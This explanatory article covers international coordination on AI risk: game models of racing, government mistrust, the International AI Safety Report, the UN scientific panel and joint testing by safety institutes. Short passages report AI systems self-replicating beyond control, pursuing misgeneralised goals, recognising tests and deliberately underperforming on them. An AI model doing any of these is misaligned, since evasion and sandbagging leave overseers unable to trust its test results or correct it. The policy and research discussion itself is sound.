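# International coordination on AI risk: mistrust between governments and disputes over shared evidence

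## Why governments facing the same risk act separately

International coordination on AI risk is the effort by governments to adjust their policies to one another's to limit dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Most of the companies that build these models are American or Chinese. The models could harm people in any country, but governments have mostly dealt with the danger separately.

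Cyberattacks are the clearest example of a danger that crosses borders. AI systems can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and a flaw in a widely used program exposes every country that uses it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report* reviews research for governments, found that criminal groups and attackers linked to states were already using general-purpose AI in their operations by the end of 2025. Biological misuse is less certain but potentially worse. A model might give a novice enough help to make a dangerous pathogen, and an outbreak would spread across borders. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. A third danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Experts disagree widely about how likely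 this is. Distance would offer little protection if it happened, since a system far cleverer than people could spread copies of itself through the internet, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

Forms of coordination differ in how much they require of governments. The least demanding are warning others of an incident and sharing test results. Governments can go further by agreeing on common ways of testing, or by notifying one another before doing something that a rival might misread. The most demanding form is accepting binding limits and letting others verify compliance. Even a warning is useful only if the government receiving it believes it, so all of these forms depend to some degree on shared evidence, meaning data or findings that governments with different interests accept as a basis for decisions, even if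 they draw different conclusions.

### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two governments each choose between restraint (slowing the most powerful models until tests show them to be safe) and racing. For each government, joint restraint is worth 4, racing while the other holds back is worth 3, joint racing 2, and holding back while the other races 0. The numbers are invented, but their order is that of the stag hunt, the parable from Rousseau that opens *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. In this kind of game, also called an assurance game, each side prefers joint restraint but will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

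How much trust is enough? Let *p* be the probability that one government assigns to the other's restraint. Its expected payoffs are:

- restraint: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint has at least as high an expected payoff as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the chance of the other's restraint at 60% will therefore race, although it would prefer that neither side did. If its rival makes the same estimate, both race and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have gotten had both shown restraint.

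If the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because leaders believe that the winner will dominate the world, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. Trust no longer helps, because even a government certain that its rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back too. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from joint restraint.

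If both governments in the earlier assurance game accept a finding, for instance that nobody could control the models a race would produce, they now value racing at 1, whether they race alone or together. Restraint is still worth 4*p*, so it is better than racing once *p* exceeds 1/4.

| Version | Joint restraint | Restraint alone | Racing alone | Joint racing | Trust needed for restraint to pay |
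|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | at least 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | no amount suffices |
| Assurance game after a finding that both accept | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | at least 1/4 |

A payoff of 0 for a government that holds back while the other races is a simplification that makes the finding look stronger. If the danger is a loss of control that harms everybody, that government will suffer too. With a payoff of −1 instead, the threshold becomes 2/5, which is still well below 2/3.

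A finding that only one government believes does much less to encourage restraint. That government's threshold falls to 1/4, but its rival's stays at 2/3, so it has little new reason to expect the rival to hold back. The rival might become more trusting if it learned of the change of mind, but only if it thought the change was sincere, and a government that merely wanted its competitor to slow down would claim to be just as alarmed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-sided belief doesn't change what either government does. The unconvinced government races regardless, and the convinced one, knowing this, races too because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. When both accept the finding and each knows that the other does, each needs less trust and has more reason to trust the other.

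People who model the AI race disagree about which of these games it is. Critics of a pause on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field) describe something like the prisoner's dilemma, in which whoever stops gives the other side the advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the dangers of the race itself make it a trust dilemma, their term for the assurance game. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how bad governments think losing control would be, relative to the value of winning safely. If they think it would be only slightly bad, both states race. If they think it would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, the situation can become an assurance game, or the leading state may pause while the one behind races to overtake it.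 The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a rough figure drawn from surveys of researchers, so its exact thresholds deserve less weight than the direction of the effect. It does support the point relevant to evidence, that governments act on the danger they perceive.

Evidence can also encourage racing. In the same model, confidence that superintelligence is achievable has this effect. Earlier work cited by Roussel and colleagues found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely, because the competitors skimp on safety. A single test result may encourage both restraint and racing, since proof that a model can break into well-defended networks shows that it is both dangerous and powerful. Jervis notes that if joint racing becomes the worst outcome while racing alone remains the best, the game turns into Chicken, in which each side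 tries to convince the other that it will never give way.

### Why governments hide or misstate what they know

The arithmetic assumes a given level of trust, and Jervis explains why that level tends to be low. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe, a problem he calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but such a navy inevitably threatened every country with a coast, trade or colonies. Leaders often fail to see that their own steps threaten others, so they may take a rival's objection as proof of bad intentions. When the US Senate examined the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by it should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues.

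Rendall and colleagues apply the dilemma to AI and expect it to be severe. If the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest, then each side's progress threatens the other, whatever its purpose. Observers cannot count AI capability as they can aircraft and missiles, and the available measurements are imprecise and often wrong. But misplaced trust can also do harm. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s, anxious not to provoke a needless conflict, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

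*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the other main account. War damages both sides, so some settlement should exist that both would prefer to fighting. Leaders who disagree about who would win could in principle pool what they know and reach a common estimate. But Fearon argues that states can fail to find a settlement because they have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. If a state gets better terms by announcing that it is strong, weak states will make the same announcement, and the listener learns nothing from it.

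Sometimes a state cannot share the truth even when sharing would help it. Before their war with Japan in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. The estimates differed largely because the Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about their own reformed army. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they might have compromised. But they had no reason to believe mere claims of Japanese strength, and an explanation detailed enough to convince them could have revealed the plan of attack. AI capabilities can create the same problem. A government could prove how well a model attacks foreign networks by revealing the flaws the model exploits, but its rival would then fix them.

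Fearon's other mechanism, the commitment problem, can arise even when both sides have complete information. In his example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings do not help, because whoever trusts wrongly is killed. A race to superintelligence has the same structure if the winner's lead is decisive, but this is disputed, and some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Ordinary politics creates a milder version of the problem, because leaders cannot bind their successors. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, lists climate accords and the World Health Organization among the arrangements from which the United States has withdrawn.

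Fearon's argument is also a reason not to attribute too much to mistrust alone. He doubts that two states would stay stuck in a pure stag hunt, since they could talk. If he is right, two governments that both held the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, and knew it, ought to reach joint restraint. If they continue to race, either each is unsure of the other's payoffs or at least one of them prefers winning to joint restraint. Shared evidence about the danger can help in both cases, but it cannot by itself make a promise binding. Inspection can help do that. Jervis argues that inspection eases the dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if the other will, because it gives warning if the other side changes course. He also argues that breaking a large bargain into small steps limits what either side can lose at once.

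### Four kinds of dispute over evidence

When governments say they disagree about the evidence, they may mean different things, and a remedy for one kind of dispute can be useless for another.

Sometimes one side withholds data for military reasons, as Japan did in 1904, or because the data belong to a company that treats them as a trade secret. Releasing the data more widely or exchanging them confidentially could then settle the dispute.

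In other cases the data are available but the recipient distrusts their source. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but made little impression in Berlin. Three days earlier, Fearon recounts, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". More warnings from the same source would hardly have helped. A government that distrusts a source needs data it can collect or check independently.

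Governments can also accept the same data and interpret it differently. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, and was willing to give up more for security. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimates, so he attributes lasting differences to the limits of human reasoning about complicated matters. AI leaves much room for such differences because a model's test performance does not reliably predict its behavior in use. It helps if governments agree beforehand which test results would count as alarming.

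Governments may disagree over who should assess the risk. One might prefer a United Nations body and another its own agencies, with each suspecting that the other's choice would favor the government that proposed it. Chatham House argues that collective decisions break down when the parties cannot agree on what counts as credible evidence or which institutions have the authority to assess it. Better measurements do not resolve this disagreement, because governments would also dispute the authority of whoever made them.

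Each of these disputes does more harm the longer it lasts. AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Governments must either act early on weak evidence and risk locking in useless or harmful rules, or wait for strong evidence that may come too late. The UN's scientific panel on AI made much the same point in its first report in July 2026. Mistrust makes the dilemma worse, because a government that doubts its rival's motives will demand stronger proof from the rival than from its own experts, and must wait longer to get it.

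### Reasons at home

Governments can refuse to coordinate for reasons other than fear of a rival. On 22 September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". This account comes from *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Earlier that day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had said that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks. Trump's objection is economic, so in the terms of the example he puts a high value on racing.

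His administration had been making this case all year. In June the State Department's Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). A White House official said Washington would press members of the G20, the group of major economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan reported in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). By 2 October Trump had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The US and Chinese governments do hold talks on AI, however.

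China's public position, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Yet Chatham House judges enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present, for different reasons. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them under its own law, so it gains little from an international agreement that constrains them. China cannot accept verification, the checking of promises by technical means or inspection, if it gives outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. China's support for UN oversight may be sincere, but it may also commit it to little if the oversight does not include inspections.

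Meanwhile, the United States and China are each gathering partners. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that 34 nations joined the United States in a statement favouring growth in June, and 29 signed an agreement in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. In August a leaked American draft letter warned dozens of countries that joining China's framework would exclude them from the American coalition. Chinese observers called this a "zero-sum geopolitical maneuver", according to *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Coalitions can create a security dilemma, in which one government's effort to secure its supply chains looks to the other like an attempt to encircle it.

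Countries without frontier AI companies have other priorities. The consultations before the UN's July meeting on AI governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many poorer states also depend on American or Chinese technology, which gives them reason to avoid offending their suppliers.

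Companies hold much of the private information about AI, whereas Fearon assumes that governments hold it. A government willing to show evidence to its rival may therefore first have to persuade its own companies to hand it over. Chatham House notes that companies have strong commercial incentives to withhold what they know about their systems' capabilities, as well as security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. Regulators largely lack both the computing power to test frontier models independently and the authority to compel full disclosure. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release.

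## Two international scientific assessments of AI, 2023 to 2026

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research that an expert body writes for governments. It may overcome some of the mistrust between them, since a government that would reject a rival's findings might accept those of scientists from many countries. Governments have set up two such assessments of AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a British summit in 2023 and focuses on dangers from the most capable models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations created in 2025, also covers AI's benefits and its effects on society. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The United States backed the first edition of the Safety Report but not the second, and voted against appointing the UN panel.

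### The Safety Report and its rules

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science. The government renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety when it introduced the report's advisers, and the report took its present name later.

The rules appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Each country that attended the summit nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as do the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The nominees meet at least twice to comment on drafts, but the chair picks the writers and has the last word on scope and wording, including when the nominees cannot agree. Anyone who still objects to the near-final text may add a dissent in a footnote or an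 appendix, so a government can record its disagreement through its nominee but cannot block or rewrite a passage.

Governments have nominated very different kinds of people. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* includes a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a chief technology officer from Sony for Japan, France's national AI coordinator, and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, so a nomination is a mild form of endorsement.

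Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, used the right to dissent in the first version, published in May 2024. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), he found its tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He did not dispute any particular finding, but he wanted later versions to cover education, democracy and human rights.

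The rules also forbid policy recommendations. In July 2026, reporters asked Bengio why the UN panel, which follows the same principle, had not proposed an international body to test new models. He said that if the panel made recommendations, "our work would become very politicized", according to a United Nations transcript. He argued that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. Leaving out recommendations also allows governments that disagree about regulation to support the same review of the evidence.

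The full first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 and listed advisers from 30 countries, including China. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries chose a permanent international home. A year later, staff of Britain's AI Security Institute were still doing that work with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. The report's writers are independent, but the UK government still supplies much of their support.

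Annual reports proved too slow to keep up with AI, so Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued an update on capabilities, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in October, and Bengio and colleagues issued another on safeguards in November. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, which came out in February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They said they did so because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and because the UN panel would be covering the wider effects.

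### Where the evidence is thin

Loss of control is the most contested subject in the second edition. According to the report, the systems of late 2025 lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways. Some of the evidence about this risk comes from small experiments. In one, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal.

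That experiment shows one way training can go wrong, but it provides little evidence of how often, or how badly, a far more capable system would fail like this in use. Bengio and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control. Experts also disagree about the level of capability at which safeguards should become mandatory. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity's existence as "complete B.S." More testing may not resolve the matter quickly, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

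There is more evidence on jobs, but it conflicts. National studies in the United States and Denmark found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Several other studies found that, since late 2022, employment had fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI but held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. Both results can be true, since young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. But most of this research measures "exposure", an estimate of how far AI could do or assist with the tasks in a job, because few countries collect data on who uses it. Economists' forecasts differ partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

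On biological weapons, the review found that models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions. It is harder to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds back a would-be attacker. A government worried about terrorism and a government worried about overregulation could both cite this part of the review accurately.

### What the United States declined to do

The second edition lists nominees from 29 countries, but none from the United States. American officials had commented on earlier drafts, but Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the final version. The government gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce, which appeared in the 2025 edition, did not respond to a request for comment. Officials may have objected to the content, or the decision may have been part of the wider American retreat from international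 arrangements.

The decision had little effect on the text, because the chair never needed American approval. American academics helped to write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its reviewers. The US government may still accept the findings, but other governments can no longer assume that it does, which matters because a shared finding encourages restraint most when each side knows that the other accepts it.

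American policy had been moving this way for a year. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI through "hand-wringing about safety". A month later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. Both episodes come from the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

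Declarations at AI summits show how much governments have been able to agree on. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, they recognised that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, including misuse and problems of control. At Bletchley and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments and companies agreed broadly to address the risks but avoided binding rules, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. About 60 countries signed the Paris declaration, which called for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", but the United States and Britain refused, as reported in Weights & Biases' *US and UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at Paris Summit*. Britain stayed involved in the scientific work and continued to run the Safety Report's secretariat. India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. In a foreword to the Safety Report's second edition, Indian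 minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion and fair access to data and computing power. The UN panel later described the summits and similar meetings as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

### The vote on a UN panel

Experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres had asked to study AI governance recommended creating the UN panel. The General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, Minkara writes. The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states discuss policy. The resolution passed unanimously, according to *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. Yet within weeks Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN that Washington "totally" rejected centralised international control of AI.

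More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats. On 4 February 2026 Guterres proposed two experts each from the United States, China and Germany, and one each from 34 other countries, including Russia and Iran, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

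The appointments would normally have been approved without a recorded vote, but the United States asked for one on 12 February. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She invoked sovereignty and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said AI was among the "technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". The panel had not yet written anything, so the dispute was about who should assess the risk.

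The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarizes the other speeches.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee. Its representative said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and so might have a conflict of interest. A promise of independence is unlikely to satisfy Ukraine while it is at war with Russia. Published declarations of interest would at least let other governments judge any conflict for themselves, and the Safety Report's rules call for openness about contributors' interests.

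Britain voted in favour and urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said those countries should have a fair part in shaping AI governance and regretted the call for a vote. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". Iran said that developing countries' voices must be heard. Few of these governments mainly wanted the panel to assess frontier risks.

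### What the panel found by July

The panel first met in March and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. The report opens with how quickly AI is improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

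Independent checking has lagged behind. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. The panel wrote that without the kind of independent assessment common in aviation and medicine, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

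Control over AI is also concentrated. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. A total of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

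The panel could also use evidence that was too recent for the Safety Report. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The makers of the Firefox browser used advanced models to help fix 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The panel noted that this ability helps both attackers and defenders.

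The panel was more cautious about AI's consequences. It reported that published forecasts of the economic effect range from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work, but it did not choose a figure. It listed seven areas in which it could not draw confident conclusions, including employment, environmental costs and the effectiveness of existing governance measures. On biological misuse by non-state groups, it found that AI was lowering the expertise needed but that the extent of the risk was poorly understood. The Safety Report had reached much the same conclusion five months earlier.

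The text reflects only a "broad consensus" among the panel's members, who don't have to endorse every point. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. If she is right, governments should not take the absence of a warning as reassurance. But it's hard to tell what the members left out. Their mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, yet the report has no section of dissenting views like the one Seoighe used. It also doesn't explain how the panel settles disputes over wording, though Britain had asked for this.

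Writing the report quickly led to some errors. The main text states that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940, but the executive summary gives the year as 1945 and omits the word "American". Errors like this don't undermine the main findings, but a government looking for a reason to dismiss the report could easily use them.

Resolution 79/325 confines the panel to civilian matters, so it can describe a model's ability to break into computer networks but cannot assess how armed forces might use that ability, which is what rival governments are likely to fear most. At a summit in Spain a week before the vote on the panel, only about a third of the countries attending backed a declaration on AI in warfare, and the United States and China declined (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

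### What governments said in Geneva and New York

The co-chairs met the General Assembly on 19 June, before publication. Bengio recalled that member states asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and their own sovereignty. He told reporters that countries without frontier models had no chance of managing the problem alone.

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, with all 193 member states invited. Guterres warned that people alive today might be "the last generation able to set the terms" for living alongside machines, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A co-chair of the session on making national rules work together said that the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to a United Nations transcript. Her request goes beyond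 a review of published research, because proving that a company or country is keeping its word requires somebody to inspect or test something.

The reception in China was favourable. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai praised the panel for reaching a high degree of scientific consensus in a very short time. Earlier, when the Safety Report's second edition appeared, the state newspaper China Daily stressed the passages on China's own AI safety framework and on voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Favourable coverage commits the Chinese government to little, since neither assessment requires a government to disclose anything or change its policy.

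The US government did not change its position. Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN General Assembly in September, citing economic growth, so a better review of the risks was unlikely to change his mind unless it also changed his view of the benefits of racing to develop AI.

### How the two designs differ

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Governments nominate advisers; the chair picks the writers | The secretary-general proposes 40 members; the General Assembly appoints them |
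| Control of the text | The chair and the writing team | The members, by broad consensus |
| Dissent | Footnote or appendix, under the 2024 rules | No separate section in the preliminary report |
| Subject | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, excluding military uses |
| Support | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila | A UN secretariat, with donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
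| US government | Backed the 2025 edition, declined to back the 2026 edition | Voted against the appointments |

Under both designs, governments influence who takes part but do not approve the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an alternative for the UN panel, in which an advisory council could amend the report and approve it, by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. The aim was to encourage political buy-in, since a government cannot easily disown a text it has voted for.

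Bengio prefers a clean separation, and pointed to the political disputes over summaries by the IPCC, the UN's climate science body. The Oxford proposal has a further weakness in this case, because two-thirds of the council could have approved a report over American objections, and the US government would hardly have felt bound by it. A unanimity rule would have bound the United States to any report the council approved, but would also have let it veto one.

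The UN panel has the broader political base, with members from 37 countries whom the General Assembly appointed in a public vote. The Safety Report has more continuity and clearer responsibility, because one person answers for the text. Its published 2024 rules also set out how disputes should be resolved, but they formally covered only the first report. The second edition's table of contents has no section for differing views, although its contributors "differ on some points".

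### Do such bodies lead to regulation?

The United States argues that AI lies outside the UN's proper role. That is an opinion no scientific finding could settle, and most of the governments that voted disagreed with it. The United States also predicts that the panel and the dialogue will end up regulating AI or stifling its development, although the panel's job is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

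Some of the panel's wording supports the charge, because it expresses opinions about what governments should do. The members wrote that AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, represent a change that "demands action". They called for a shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that persuade and manipulate people, and described this as the "most urgent governance shift required". They also wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and named a UN-based platform as a promising place to continue talks. The suggestion of a UN platform is particularly awkward because the panel is a UN body whose largest critic says the UN is reaching beyond its mandate.

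Guterres was blunter, telling governments at the launch "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported. But he holds a political office, and he left before the co-chairs presented their findings, which he said was out of respect for the panel's independence. Reporters then pressed the co-chairs to recommend that an international body check new models before release, and both refused. One reporter made the opposite complaint to the US government's, that climate scientists had spent decades describing a problem without getting governments to act.

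Readers can also see recommendations in a report that makes none. IISD, a Canadian research institute, titled its summary of the 2026 Safety Report *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Bengio's team had described safeguards and their weaknesses but recommended no policies.

The prediction has little support so far. Neither body can make law, and neither has led to a binding international rule. In the Safety Report's first year, the political trend was in the opposite direction, as the European Union backed away from its strictest proposals. Some jurisdictions have begun to turn companies' voluntary safety practices into legal duties, but the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before either assessment existed. The UN panel is less than a year old, so its effect is harder to judge. The charge does fairly apply to several sentences in the panel's report, which its members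 could have cut without losing any evidence.

### One chair, two reports

At least four of the UN panel's 40 members have also worked on the Safety Report. Besides Bengio, they include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, who are senior advisers to the report, and Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee to it in July 2025. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's nominee to the report at that time, coordinates the panel's secretariat.

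The texts overlap as well. The UN panel took the idea of the evidence dilemma from the Safety Report, and cited the report when warning that assurance depends on developers' goodwill. Governments should therefore not treat the two bodies' agreement about frontier risks as independent confirmation. A government that distrusts Bengio's judgement, perhaps because he has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, has some reason to discount both.

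The two assessments overlap little on other subjects. For example, the panel reported that machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Safety Report's narrower scope leaves little room for such evidence, which matters a great deal to countries that import AI systems.

The panel also includes people who were never part of the Bletchley process. Russia, Iran, Pakistan and South Africa have no nominees to the Safety Report, but experts from all four joined Americans and Chinese in warning that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work. She was a participant, the project was hurried, and the members were mostly reviewing research that others had published. Still, her account suggests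 that scientists from rival countries can agree on how to describe the danger even while their governments argue about who has the right to do so.

The overlap would matter less if the two bodies had different chairs, or if the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its members' disagreements. The panel's next annual report is due before the UN holds the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

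## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Their work can add new evidence to the research that the Safety Report and the UN panel review. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluations can be harder for governments to share than expected, even though two institutes can put the same questions to the same model. When three institutes tried this in 2024, they got different scores and had to compare their code to find out why.

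### The network and its new name

Institutes and similar offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They launched what the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called a new phase of cooperation, building on a statement governments had issued at the Seoul summit in May. China is not a member. The founders had promised to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but each could decide what that meant for its own institute, according to the think tank CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*.

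In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator. The UK government attributed the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) placed the decision in a wider trend. The US government was already moving away from the phrase "AI safety", so it probably found the new name easier to accept, though the British announcement does not mention this.

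The network was still active in 2026. Its members met in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance document. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still lists the United States as a member. UK AISI announced that Britain had also made separate agreements with Australia's institute in May and with Germany in June. Germany belongs to the network only through the EU.

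### Three rounds of testing

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024. They wanted to learn about the testing process rather than the model, so they used easy public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States.

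The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on how much reasoning the model could write and to parsing, in which software extracts the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second round, held in February 2025 according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It tested whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests in all ten, and that both human annotators and an AI model graded the answers. Using one laboratory made the languages easier to compare, but it could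 not show whether a second laboratory would have gotten the same results.

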